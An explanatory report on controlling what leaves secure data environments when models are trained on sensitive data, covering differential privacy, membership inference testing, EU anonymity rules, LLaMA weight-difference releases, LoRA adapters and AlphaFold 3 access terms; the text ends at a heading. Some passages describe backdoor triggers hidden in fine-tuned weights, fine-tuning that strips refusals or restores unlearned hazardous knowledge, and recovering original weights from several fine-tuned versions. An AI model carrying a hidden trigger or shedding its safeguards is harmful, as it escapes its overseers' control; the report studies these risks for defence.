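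In May 2026, BNSSG ICB's *Secure Data Environment (SDE) Policies and/or Procedures* (2026), an NHS reply to a freedom of information request, stated that the environment for South West England had no live project and was still writing its procedures for exporting findings and code. The environment expected to develop them from pilot projects within six months.

Ritchie and colleagues think secure environments can review trained models in detail, because a researcher may ask to release hundreds of tables but only one finished model. Detailed review might be less feasible for a developer who lets approved users fine-tune a restricted model, because people can produce adapters quickly and in large numbers.

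### Training with differential privacy

Researchers can also limit what a model leaks while they train it. With differentially private training, the software calculates how each record would change the weights, caps that change, and adds random noise to the total, so no single person can have a large effect. For models that store records or have enough parameters to memorise them, GRAIMATTER recommends this method or training on aggregated data. SACRO-ML automatically switches to differentially private training for model types that support it.

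The noise makes the model less accurate, especially for small groups. For example, at ε = 0.1, a standard way of protecting the number of patients with a complication changes that number by ten on average, up or down. That shifts the complication rate by 0.1 percentage points among 10,000 patients, but by ten points among 100, which would make the result useless. The loss of accuracy in a neural network doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly, but the noise similarly tends to obscure rare conditions before common ones, and a hospital may want a model precisely because it is good at spotting rare conditions.

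Preen and Smith are sceptical of differentially private training. They cite a review that found practical problems with it and concluded that ordinary measures against overfitting (fitting the training data too closely) often work better. They also point out that the guarantee is weaker for groups, because ε is multiplied by the number of people in the group. For the 14 excluded pupils in the example of class disclosure, the limit at ε = 0.1 is e^1.4, so their records together could make a result up to about four times as likely.

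However, differential privacy is the only method discussed here whose protection doesn't depend on which attacks the reviewer tried. Ordinary measures against overfitting may produce a more accurate model that also resists current attacks, but they don't guarantee protection against later ones. The better choice depends on whether anyone could withdraw the model if it turned out to leak data.

### Keeping the model inside

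A secure environment can run a model as a query service instead of releasing it, so that a doctor or researcher sends a patient's details and gets a prediction back. Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson (2025) report in *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment* that Dementias Platform UK, which gives researchers access to dementia data, has developed secure hosting for models. It has also developed federated learning, in which several institutions train a shared model without pooling their records. Outsiders can test a model or continue its training without seeing the data behind it.

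Running the service lets staff log questions, close an account, or withdraw the model when someone publishes a new attack, none of which they can do once the model file has left the environment. Running the service also removes the risk from stored records and hidden images, as long as the answers don't reproduce them.

The service doesn't prevent membership inference, however. The likelihood ratio attack can work without the model's weights if its answers include a probability. The attacker also needs data similar to the model's training data to build the reference models.

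Limiting the number of queries to a model helps more against some attacks than others. An attacker guessing a patient's age might have to submit her record 100 times, once for each possible age, which staff could easily notice. Testing whether her record was in the training data might take only one query. Returning only "high risk" or "low risk" instead of a percentage would hinder both attacks but would be less useful to her doctor. GRAIMATTER recommends that an outside party test any such limits before a secure environment relies on them.

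Someone also has to run and pay for a hosted model for as long as people use it. That may require staff and processors for years, whereas an exported model costs the secure environment nothing after release. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* nevertheless proposes that secure environments never release the raw weights of models trained on the most hazardous biological data. The weights would stay inside because of what someone could do with them, which is also why many developers restrict theirs.

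Researchers trained the national version of Foresight in NHS England's secure data environment, using de-identified records covering about 57 million people. They planned to keep the model there. Like Delphi-2M, it predicts the next event in a patient's medical history. In 2025 the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that the training data included family doctors' records, which doctors had agreed to share for research on COVID-19. The two organisations said nobody had consulted them and questioned whether training such a model fell within that purpose. NHS England paused the project that June, and its status since then is unclear.

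An output check could not have settled this dispute, because nobody had asked to take the model out. The doctors objected to the project itself, which under the Five Safes must be approved before work starts. A developer could face the same problem with restricted weights if an approved user fine-tuned the base model for a purpose the developer had not agreed to and kept the result inside the secure environment.

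## European rules on when a released model counts as anonymous

European Union law sets the standard for how much a released model may leak, whereas Britain's secure environments mostly decide this for themselves. A 2025 regulation on the European Health Data Space, which covers the reuse of health records across the EU, lets researchers work on the records only inside a secure environment. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, a position paper by Rickard Brännvall and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE, explains that Article 73(2) makes output checking a legal duty. The public bodies that grant access must review each download request, so that researchers can download only non-personal data. A model trained on patients' records can presumably leave only if it is not itself personal data.

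Whether a released model counts as anonymous depends on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which covers any information relating to an identifiable person. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so it doesn't stop a custodian from sharing an anonymous model with anyone. However, a custodian who wrongly believes a model is anonymous may disclose patients' data.

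### The test for a model

In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB replied in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it is not, and that authorities must judge each model separately. A model built to reveal information about people in its training data can't be anonymous. One example is a model fine-tuned on a man's recordings to imitate his voice. For any other model, the likelihood of two events has to be insignificant for every person in the training data:

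- someone extracts that person's data directly from the weights
- someone obtains it by querying the model, deliberately or by accident.

The assessment has to cover every means that the custodian or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time, the technology and the other information they could get.

The EDPB holds that information encoded in a model's weights can still relate to a person, even though the weights are only numbers. Five months earlier, according to Brännvall and colleagues, Hamburg's data protection authority had argued that large language models do not store personal data, so people have no data protection rights over the model itself. The EDPB's test makes this dispute less important, because a tester can try to extract personal data from a model without first settling whether the weights store it.

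A model that only a hospital's staff can use may need less testing than one that anyone can download. CNIL, the French data protection authority, has a flowchart for these decisions. In most cases the developer should attack the model to see whether it reveals training data. If the model does reveal training data, the developer can either comply with the GDPR or put the model inside a protected system, much like a query service, and then attack that system too. If people are unlikely to get personal data out of the system, its users may presume that the GDPR doesn't apply to their use of it, even though the model inside is not anonymous.

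The EDPB also lists evidence that an authority could consider, such as how the developer filtered the training data, how the number of parameters compares with the amount of data, and who tested the model and how. None of this is conclusive, and resistance to known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. A developer who can't document effective protection may breach the GDPR's accountability rule even if nobody has demonstrated a leak.

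### Anonymous for one recipient, personal for another

In July 2026 the EDPB published a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which cover models as well as other data. The final version is meant to replace guidance from 2014, according to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on draft guidelines on anonymisation* reports that the public consultation ended on October 30. The EDPB does not appear to have adopted a final version since then, and Brännvall and colleagues still treated the text as a draft in November, so the details may change.

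Under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. In the EDPB's example, a hospital sends an independent research institute excerpts from patient records that don't identify anyone by themselves. The hospital can match the excerpts to its patients, so they are personal data for the hospital. They are anonymous for the institute if it has no reasonable way to do the same. But if the institute were only analysing them on the hospital's behalf, they would be personal data for both.

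A custodian can assess each recipient's abilities (the contextual approach) or ignore the differences between recipients (the simplified approach). Either way, the data pass if they meet three criteria, which are roughly that nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other information about that person, or infer something specific about them from the data. Data that fail a criterion may still be found anonymous after further analysis.

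An airlock could use both approaches. The custodian knows what the researchers inside can do and which other data they hold, and might know as much about a partner laboratory with similar controls. For a model that anyone can download, Brännvall and colleagues consider the simplified approach the natural choice.

### With and without one person's data

Inference is the main risk for most trained models, but the draft accepts inferences that could be made just as well without the person's own records. For example, a woman might use a hospital's model to estimate whether her neighbour, who smokes and has diabetes, will have to return to hospital. The draft would accept this inference if she could make it just as well using a model trained without the neighbour's records.

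The draft guidelines compare two releases to distinguish general knowledge from a leak. Let D be the original data, D′ the same data without one person's records, and A the procedure that turns data into a release, in this case training. A(D) is the real model, and A(D′) is the model the same training would have produced without the neighbour's records. If both models put his chance of returning at about 40 percent, the inference draws on patients in general. If A(D) puts it at 95 percent and A(D′) at 40 percent, the inference relies on his own records.

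Retraining a large model once for each patient would be too expensive. Testers can instead compare people in the training set with people held back from it, as British secure environments do. They should choose the two groups at random before training. Researchers studying language models have often assembled the groups after training instead. In eight collections built this way, an attack that did not use the model did better than the attacks being evaluated, because the groups differed in other ways.

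Once a secure environment deletes the original data, nobody can repeat the comparison. Under the draft, an inference is then presumed not to rely on the person's data unless someone shows otherwise. This could favour a custodian who deletes the data early without testing the model, which is a good reason to require a test report before deletion. The EDPB leaves open whether a reviewer should compare the two models' weights or only their answers.

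### Formal, empirical and indirect evidence

Brännvall and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence. Formal evidence is a mathematical guarantee, usually differential privacy, which limits the difference between A(D) and A(D′) whatever attack someone tries. If an attacker initially thinks there is a probability p that a patient was in the data, seeing the release can raise that probability to at most

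e^ε p / (e^ε p + 1 − p)

At ε = 1, a suspicion of 1 percent can rise to 2.7 percent, and one of 50 percent to 73 percent. At ε = 10, a suspicion of 1 percent could rise to 99.6 percent, so the guarantee would offer very little protection. Many deployments have used values between 1 and 20. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set an acceptable value.

Empirical evidence comes from attacking the model. A successful attack shows a leak, unless luck or a flaw in the test explains it, but a failed attack shows much less. A formal guarantee complements this evidence by setting an upper limit on the leakage, while a sound attack sets a lower limit.

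Indirect evidence, such as the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data, can inform a judgement about the risk but does not measure it. A large gap is a sign that the model has retained details of its training records. A small gap is less informative because it is an average, and a few patients may still be exposed.

FCAI's *How can we ensure anonymity of AI systems?* (2025) reports that a large image model trained on a large dataset and then fine-tuned on a small sensitive one was less vulnerable than a model trained on the sensitive data alone. Larger datasets also helped, but according to the University of Helsinki's *How to ensure anonymity of AI systems?*, effectively eliminating the risk would require impractically large ones. The fine-tuning result is encouraging for a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its patients' letters, but it comes from images and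 doesn't cover the people in the base model's training data.

Findata, the Finnish authority that grants permits to reuse health and social data, relies heavily on indirect evidence. According to Brännvall and colleagues, a permit holder who wants to export a model fills in a form with 28 questions about the model and its intended use, its training data and performance, any privacy-enhancing techniques, and anonymity. One question is whether anyone has tested the model's resistance to attacks. Findata then checks the model's anonymity through a risk-based assessment.

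This goes further than UK Biobank's policy because someone other than the researcher makes the decision. Good answers may be enough for a regression with a few coefficients and several thousand patients. But the answers come from someone who wants to export the model, and they can't reveal a leak in a large neural network if nobody has looked for one.

### What a failed attack proves

Brännvall and colleagues argue that a failed attack is a measurement, and that a reviewer needs to know its detection limit, bias and uncertainty to interpret it. The detection limit is the smallest leak the test would reliably find. Bias is a systematic tendency to overstate or understate the leak, and uncertainty is how much the result could vary by chance.

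Suppose a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand, and a tester runs it on 1,000 training records. Even if the model leaks nothing, the test will flag one record on average. It will flag three or more in 8 percent of such runs, and four or more in 1.9 percent. To keep the risk of a false conclusion below 5 percent, the tester must see at least four flagged records before reporting a leak.

Now suppose that the model exposes a few patients and the attack catches all of them. False alarms among the other patients add to the count, so the tester may find a leak even if fewer than four patients are exposed:

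| Exposed patients | Chance of at least four flags |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 100% |

With three exposed patients, the test misses the leak more than a third of the time. If the attack detects only half of the exposed patients, 12 must be exposed for the test to find the leak at least 95 percent of the time. If the attack detects one in ten, 67 must be exposed.

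If the test flags one record, the number expected by chance, the tester still can't conclude that no patient is exposed. At 95 percent confidence, the result is compatible with a leak affecting up to 3.7 patients in a thousand, even if the attack detects every exposed patient.

A larger test can detect a smaller share of exposed records, but that share may represent more people. With 100,000 records and the same false alarm rate, the tester needs 118 flags, and the smallest leak the test can reliably find affects about 36 people. A test that adds up flags across many people can't show that the risk is insignificant for every individual, as the legal standard requires. Under that standard, an attack can count as successful if it works against just one person.

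Bias can also be large, and a tester with poor reference data could make a model look much safer than it is. In one experiment on a fine-tuned language model, an attack identified 18.9 percent of the training records at a false alarm rate of 1 percent when the tester had trained a reference model on data from the same source. With similar data from another source, the attack identified only 4.9 percent.

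Brännvall and colleagues want testers to validate an attack in advance on cases where they know how much leaks, as other fields do with their tests. For example, EU rules allow a laboratory to screen food for drug residues only with a validated method that wrongly passes at most 5 percent of non-compliant samples. The developers of Anonymeter, a tool for testing generated data, ran a similar check by building releases in which a known share of the records were copies of real ones and seeing whether the reported risk rose with that share. For one of the tool's three attacks, the reported risk did not rise with the share on two of the datasets.

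An attack validated on one model may not work on the next, because its success depends on the model, the data and the training. A tester can partly address this by planting invented records, called canaries, in the training data of the model under review. If the attack can't find the canaries, its failure to find real patients is weak evidence that they can't be found. The tester still has to assume that the most exposed patients resemble the canaries.

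Some researchers think membership inference is a smaller threat than such tests suggest. A 2026 review by Jebreel and colleagues, which the RISE team cites, sets five conditions for a realistic attack, including that it works on a model that is not overfitted and produces almost no false alarms. None of the attacks they reviewed met all five. This is a good argument against refusing to release a model over a weak statistical signal, but it doesn't show that later attacks will fail.

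The proposal for validated tests is untried. Brännvall and colleagues did not evaluate any test methods for the paper, and they leave it to lawyers to decide how small a risk counts as insignificant.

### Releases that nobody can withdraw

Under the draft guidelines, a custodian must consider foreseeable advances in technology, and data that later become identifiable count as personal again. The operators of a query service can respond to a better attack, although users keep the answers they already have. If weights have been released publicly, legally reclassifying them as personal data would not recover the copies people have already downloaded.

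A tester can allow for some of this by assuming an unusually well-informed attacker, such as one who knows every training record except the target's. This covers attackers who know more than expected but may not cover a better method of attack. Differential privacy would cover better methods, if the developer has implemented it correctly and chosen a small enough ε.

Patients may also ask a hospital to erase their data after it has released a model. The hospital could retrain the model without their records, but the old weights would remain in circulation. Retraining can expose other people, too. Carlini and colleagues removed the 10% of records most exposed to an attack and trained new models on the rest. Some records that had been safe became vulnerable. The researchers suggest that removing the most unusual records made others unusual by comparison.

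### When anonymity carries over from data to model

Secure environments could avoid much of this testing if a model trained on anonymous data were always anonymous. Brännvall and colleagues set out an argument for this and the conditions it needs. Training can't add information about the people in the data. If X stands for the facts about those people, D for everything used to build the model, and M for the model, then

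I(X; M) ≤ I(X; D)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose the researchers inside can't identify anyone from the data, and the recipient has no knowledge or resources that they lack. Then the recipient can't identify anyone from the model either.

For a published model, the argument works only if the data would be anonymous for anyone. A recipient who knows less than the researchers overall may still know a fact the researchers don't, and that fact may identify someone. For example, a company might train a model on a phone operator's customer records without knowing who the customers are. If the company publishes the model, the operator can download it and still has the customers' names.

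The condition also has to hold for as long as the recipient has the model, which may be forever if the weights are released. A breach elsewhere could later give the recipient the missing names. And a model may make it easy to infer something that would have taken skill and computing power to get from the data. The argument covers this only if the researchers inside the secure environment are as free to use the model as the recipient is.

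Finally, D has to cover everything that went into the model, including any pre-trained base model. Suppose a hospital removes all identifying details from its letters and uses them to fine-tune a language model. If the base model has memorised a woman's blog post about her illness, the fine-tuned model may repeat it, with her name, even though she was never a patient at the hospital. The argument doesn't apply here because the base model was not anonymous, even though the letters were.

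The hospital will find this hard to rule out because, without the base model's training data, it can't compare models trained with and without the woman's blog post. It has to rely largely on the developer's documentation. The EDPB separately expects organisations that deploy someone else's model to make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it lawfully.

### When the base model is the secret

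The carry-over argument is much less useful to a developer who wants to protect the base model. Let W be its weights, D the hospital's letters and F the fine-tuned weights. The same inequality gives

I(W; F) ≤ I(W; W, D)

This means only that the fine-tuned weights reveal no more about the base model than the base model itself does. That limit protects patients in the privacy case because the researchers start with data from which they can't identify anyone. Here the researchers start with the base model's weights, which are the secret, so the same limit would let them release those weights in full.

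The argument does support sharing F with someone who already has W, since that person learns nothing new about the base model. This fits NIH's rule that approved users may share generative models only with other approved users. But the recipient may still gain a dangerous ability. If the fine-tuning removed the base model's refusals, the recipient gets a model without them and doesn't need the skill or computing power to do the fine-tuning.

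The argument also applies to models trained only on a restricted model's answers. If the developer has already made the answers public, a model trained on them and other public material can't reveal more about W than the answers do. The difficult decision is whether to release the answers in the first place, and the developer would have to consider what someone could build from all of them together.

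The comparison with and without one person's data may be easier to adapt. A reviewer could compare what a recipient can do with an artifact to what they could do with one made the same way from an openly available model. If a spreadsheet of 1,000 invented patient records is no more useful than one from an open model, releasing it would give away little that depends on the restricted weights. Fine-tuned weights would fail this test if the restricted model was much more capable than the open one.

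Differential privacy is unlikely to help with this comparison. Moderate noise can hide one patient among thousands, but the base model shapes nearly everything about the fine-tuned weights. Noise strong enough to hide its influence would make the weights useless.

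## LLaMA in 2023: fine-tuned weights and adapters of a restricted model

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers whose applications it approved. Researchers who trained new models from LLaMA soon wanted to publish them, but the new weights were slightly altered copies of Meta's. Two university teams therefore published only the difference between their weights and Meta's, which was useless without a copy of LLaMA. By then LLaMA had leaked, so anyone could get a copy.

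### Access by application

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (February 24, 2023) announced four models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta wanted researchers without large computing budgets to be able to study such models. To prevent misuse, it allowed only non-commercial research and decided case by case which academics, public bodies, civil society groups and industry laboratories could get the weights.

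In terms of the Five Safes, Meta vetted people and limited their projects through a licence, but it did not control the setting or the outputs. Approved researchers received copies of the weights, much as UK Biobank's researchers downloaded volunteers' records before 2024. Nobody reviewed what they made from the weights before it left their computers.

Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* allowed a researcher to copy and distribute the software and make derivative works, solely for her own non-commercial research. The licence was personal and ended immediately if she tried to transfer it without Meta's written consent. A colleague therefore seems to have needed their own licence to use her fine-tuned weights.

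CyberScoop reported that someone posted a download link for LLaMA on the message board 4chan on a Friday in early March, and that copies spread through file-sharing networks. Someone also proposed adding a link to Meta's own GitHub page. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) pointed out that anyone could now download the model, alter it and use it however they wished.

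### Publishing only the difference

On March 13, after the leak, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version of LLaMA 7B that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained it on 52,000 examples written by text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. Training took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison by five of the researchers, Alpaca won 90 times and the OpenAI model 89 times.

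The team published its data and training recipe immediately, but asked Meta for guidance before releasing the weights. It prohibited commercial use, partly because LLaMA's licence did and because OpenAI's terms forbade using its model to develop competitors. A derived artifact can thus come with conditions from two developers, and a reviewer would have to check both sets.

Stanford later published Alpaca's weights as a difference from LLaMA's because they were based on LLaMA, according to the European Open Source AI Index, a catalogue that records which parts of AI models are public. *Vicuna* (2023), posted on March 30 by LMSYS, a group from several universities, describes fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. Fine-tuning the 13B version cost around $300. LMSYS also released the first version of Vicuna's weights as a difference, to comply with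 LLaMA's licence, according to the documentation for its FastChat software.

Here is the method with three invented weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.50 | −1.20 | 0.80 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.53 | −1.21 | 0.80 |
| Published difference | +0.03 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Someone who has LLaMA can add the last row to the first to get the fine-tuned model. The instructions from tatsu-lab, the Stanford team's account, are to convert Meta's weights to the right format, download the difference and run a short program. Someone without LLaMA can't do this, because a difference of +0.03 could be a change from 0.50 to 0.53 or from 7.00 to 7.03. LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* warns that the difference can't be used directly.

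A weight difference has as many numbers as the model, so the file for a 7B model can be as large as the model. A checker at an airlock couldn't tell a difference from a full model by size. But a developer with the base model could easily test the file, because a genuine difference produces a working model when added to the base and nonsense when run alone.

The method also fails if anyone publishes the sum of LLaMA and the difference. The user myaniu did this on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, posting the complete model as *Vicuna-7B*, and labelled it with a licence that permits commercial use. Anyone could subtract the published difference from these weights (0.53 − 0.03 = 0.50) and recover LLaMA. This is differencing applied to weights, although the leak had already made it unnecessary.

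### What the leak did to the arrangement

The protection in a difference release depends entirely on control of the base model. If LLaMA had stayed with approved researchers, Meta would in effect have decided who could run Alpaca or Vicuna, but LLaMA had already leaked, so anyone willing to ignore the licence could run both. The European Open Source AI Index makes the same point about StableVicuna, which was also released as a difference while a leaked version of LLaMA was circulating widely.

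Alpaca and Vicuna both came out after the leak, so they aren't evidence of how well releasing only the weight differences would protect a base model that had stayed secret. The practice kept the universities from distributing Meta's weights themselves and left Meta formally in charge of who could use them. That matters to an institution that wants to honour its contract, but it did little to limit who could use the models. On June 22, LMSYS released a new version of Vicuna as complete weights, though it was still based on LLaMA. FastChat's version notes list the change without a reason.

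Taori and colleagues also argued that their recipe was so simple that publishing the weights as well would add little risk. This is convincing for recipients who already have the base model, since they could repeat the training for less than $100. For a restricted model that hasn't leaked, the argument would support sharing a fine-tuned version with approved users but not with anyone else, because outsiders have no base model on which to repeat the training.

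### What an adapter contains

An adapter is also a difference, but a much smaller one. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the common design described at the beginning, the change to each table of weights is the product of two thin tables, B and A. Suppose B is a single column containing 1, 2 and 3, and A is a single row containing 2, 0 and 1. Their product is

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |
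| 6 | 0 | 3 |

Six numbers have produced a table of nine, but every row is a multiple of the same row, so training can't change each weight independently. Such a table has rank 1. At rank 8, each row is a mixture of the same eight rows, which lets training change the weights much more freely and still saves a great deal of space when the tables are large.

For a 7B model like LLaMA, a typical adapter has rank 8 and changes two tables of 4,096 by 4,096 in each of 32 layers. Each table's share is 65,536 numbers, as in the earlier example, so the size of the adapter is

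65,536 × 2 × 32 = 4,194,304 numbers in total

At two bytes (16 bits) per number, this comes to about 8 MB. The base model has about 6.7 billion numbers and takes up about 13.5 GB, about 1,600 times as much.

An 8 MB file can't contain a 13.5 GB model, and a dishonest user who filled such files with pieces of the base model would need about 1,600 of them to take all of it. An airlock could therefore enforce a size limit automatically, provided it also kept a running total for each project, as a genomic service could do for published markers. This is one of the few checks on model files that would work even if the researcher were dishonest.

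However, a small part of a model can be very valuable to someone who has the rest. In *LoREnc*, Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026) removed the four strongest patterns from each table of weights in an image generator, Stable Diffusion, and moved them into the adapters of authorised users. The generator then produced incoherent images unless it was run with the adapters and the right keys, which restored its original performance. The adapters made the running model only 0.19 percent larger. A size limit therefore protects a base model well if it has stayed inside the secure environment, but much less well if some of its weights are already public.

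The user can also merge an adapter into the base by calculating W + BA and saving the result as a complete set of weights. The merged file comes from the same training as the adapter, but it is 13.5 GB and runs without the base. Anyone who receives it has the base for most purposes, and the same is true of a model whose weights have all been fine-tuned. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) gives some support for this from a later Meta model, LLaMA3-8B. Fine-tuning it on 170,000 examples of common-sense reasoning mainly strengthened the largest patterns in the weights and left the rest largely unchanged. The study compared the overall strength of the patterns and did not try to rebuild the original weights, but a recipient who wants the model's abilities doesn't need the originals.

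A developer could therefore let adapters out and keep merged or fully fine-tuned weights inside. The rule would be easy to apply, because a file of several gigabytes is obviously not an ordinary adapter.

### What the training added

An adapter can still reveal its training data, such as a hospital's discharge letters. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) brings together 15 membership inference attacks on language models with adapters. Some use the original base model as a reference, so an attacker could check, for example, whether the adapted model assigns a letter a much higher probability than the base model does.

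This test takes less computation than fine-tuning 100 reference models, as the likelihood ratio attack would require, but the comparison is cruder. The adapted model may assign a letter a higher probability simply because it has learned the hospital's style, so a tester would still need held-back letters to compare against.

*WARP* (2026) shows that weights can also reveal what kinds of text were used in training. The method estimated the proportions of different sources from how fine-tuning had changed the weights of small language models, including BERT and GPT-2. A company might regard these proportions as a trade secret. They would not directly expose any patient, so a checker who looked only for information about individuals would let the weights through.

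Someone might also train a hidden behaviour into a model, such as a response to a secret phrase. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) proposes a way to find the phrase by comparing the model's weights with those of harmless fine-tuned versions of the same base. It also reports that an earlier method, which only classifies models as tampered or clean, always ranked a tampered model above a clean one at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, the size of the smallest LLaMA, it did so 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A reviewer who only inspects the file can't yet rule out such a behaviour in a large model.

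### What several fine-tuned versions reveal together

Releasing a merged model gives others most of the base model's abilities, but not its exact weights. This difference may matter to a developer that publishes only a version trained to refuse dangerous requests and keeps the original private.

*Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that several merged versions of a model can reveal its original weights. Each version contains the same base weights plus its own low-rank change. One version isn't enough to separate the two, but an attacker with several can look for the one set of base weights that differs from each version by only a low-rank change. The attacker needs no training data and doesn't have to run the models.

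Horwitz and colleagues recovered the original weights of Stable Diffusion from five fine-tuned versions, which people had posted on a public marketplace for other reasons. On a scale where zero means identical images, the recovered model scored 0.009 against the original, while the fine-tuned versions averaged 0.514. For Mistral-7B, a language model about the size of the smallest LLaMA, they used 12 versions fine-tuned on example answers and eight that had also been trained on which of two answers to prefer. Recovering the weights took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop processors.

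A checker who reviewed each of the 12 files separately could approve them all and still release the original, because the danger comes from combining them, as with the two pay averages and the half million genetic markers. The developer would have to count every merged version of the same base, including those from different projects and those that users had shared privately. Keeping merged models inside the secure environment would be simpler. Adapters released as separate files don't create this problem, because they contain no copy of the base.

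Horwitz and colleagues tested only models with merged low-rank changes. They expected fully fine-tuned models, in which every weight can change independently, to be the hardest case and left them for later research. In 2024 they knew of no defence.

Two years later, Ahn and colleagues still treated this as the leading method of recovering weights, and designed their protection partly to resist it. In their tests on Stable Diffusion, the method failed to recover the protected weights even with many versions. Retraining the damaged model on 100,000 examples was more successful, raising its score for matching images to captions from 0.118 to 0.231, compared with 0.267 for the original. Ahn and colleagues consider this far below the original, but the retraining recovered about three quarters of the loss caused by the protection. They claim practical resistance, not a mathematical guarantee, and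 assume that the keys stay in secure hardware.

### Open weights and hosted fine-tuning

Meta made difference releases unnecessary for its next models by letting users redistribute the weights. The *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, from July 2023, allows people to distribute the model and anything they derive from it, as long as they include a copy of the agreement. LMSYS moved Vicuna to Llama 2 on August 1. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* adds that anyone who uses the model or its outputs to train another model, and distributes that model, must begin its name with "Llama". These terms still apply when a derived artifact is passed on, but they don't restrict who can get the base model.

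A developer that wants to keep its weights to itself can offer hosted fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains the model on them and runs the result as a query service. The customer can use the tuned model but never receives the weights or the adapter. Adapters also take up little storage. A thousand of the 8 MB size would take up about 8.4 GB, less than one copy of the 7B base model.

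The developer can also alter the model after the customer's training. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested methods of removing hazardous knowledge from a language model. None of them withstood further fine-tuning, so they would offer little protection once the weights had left the developer's control. But reapplying the paper's own correction after the fine-tuning lowered the model's score on a test of hazardous biology again, even when the fine-tuning had used the material the model was supposed to forget. Reapplying the correction took little computation, and only someone who still controls the weights can insist on it.

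Stanford had a similar advantage with its public demo of Alpaca. It filtered and watermarked the answers, but acknowledged that people could get around both measures once they had the weights. It later closed the demo because of hosting costs and because its filters were inadequate.

Hosted fine-tuning works less well when the customer's data are also confidential. A hospital that can't let its letters leave a secure environment can't upload them to a developer. If the developer won't let its weights leave either, they would need an environment that both trust. Both would have to approve any adapter trained there, the hospital after checking what it reveals about patients and the developer after checking what it enables people to do. For independent researchers, the problem is that other scientists can't examine an adapter that stays with the provider, and nobody can run it if the provider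 withdraws the base model.

### When a modified model counts as new

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Someone who modifies such a model may become the provider of a new one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the Commission limits the new provider's duties to the modification.

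If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the limit is a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 for models that the law classes as posing systemic risk, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes the one-third limit as a presumption. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the limit.

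Stanford's fine-tuning of Alpaca was far below the one-third threshold. LMSYS puts the training of the 7B LLaMA at 82,000 processor-hours, a third of which is about 27,300. Alpaca's fine-tuning took 24 processor-hours, so if the processors were comparable, the threshold was more than 1,100 times what Stanford used.

The threshold would be a poor guide to which models can leave a secure environment, because it measures the effort put into a change rather than its effect. A few hours of training turned LLaMA into a model that people rated about as highly as a commercial one, and fine-tuning can also restore hazardous knowledge that a developer has tried to remove. The threshold may still be a sensible way to decide who must document a model.

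## AlphaFold 3: approved access to weights, with terms on outputs and derived models

Since November 2024, Google has given the weights of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's structure prediction model, to approved researchers at universities and other non-commercial organisations. Meta had shared LLaMA's weights in much the same way, but Google also set terms for AlphaFold 3's outputs. A researcher may publish a structure that AlphaFold 3 predicts, but she may not train a similar model on it or let anyone else do so. Google relies on a contract because nobody checks her files before they leave her computer.

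### Why Google restricted the model

AlphaFold 3 takes a list of molecules, such as a protein and a possible drug, and predicts the three-dimensional structure they form together. Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* compares part of the method to an AI image generator, except that the model starts from a cloud of atoms. Chemists can use the prediction to help judge whether the drug will fit the protein before anyone makes the drug.

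When *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024, Google released neither the code nor the weights. Scientists could use the model only through a web server, which limited the number of predictions and did not let them test proteins with potential drugs. According to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, Google said this struck the right balance between research access and its commercial interests. Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company spun out of DeepMind, was already using the model.

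GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* reports that more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. Critics objected that other researchers couldn't reproduce the published results without the code or weights. On November 11, Google released the code and let academics apply for the weights (The Decoder, *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use*, 2024). McKay (2024), in *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia*, called this a significant change from the original plan.

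Safety seems to have played a smaller part. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece from the biochemists' society ASBMB, found no explicit statement that DeepMind had limited access because of biosecurity. DeepMind had given a safety reason for an earlier model, AlphaMissense, releasing the code but withholding other parts to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications". The commercial motive also fits the terms for AlphaFold 3, which divide users by whether they work for a company, a poor guide to whether they are dangerous.

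### Applying for a copy

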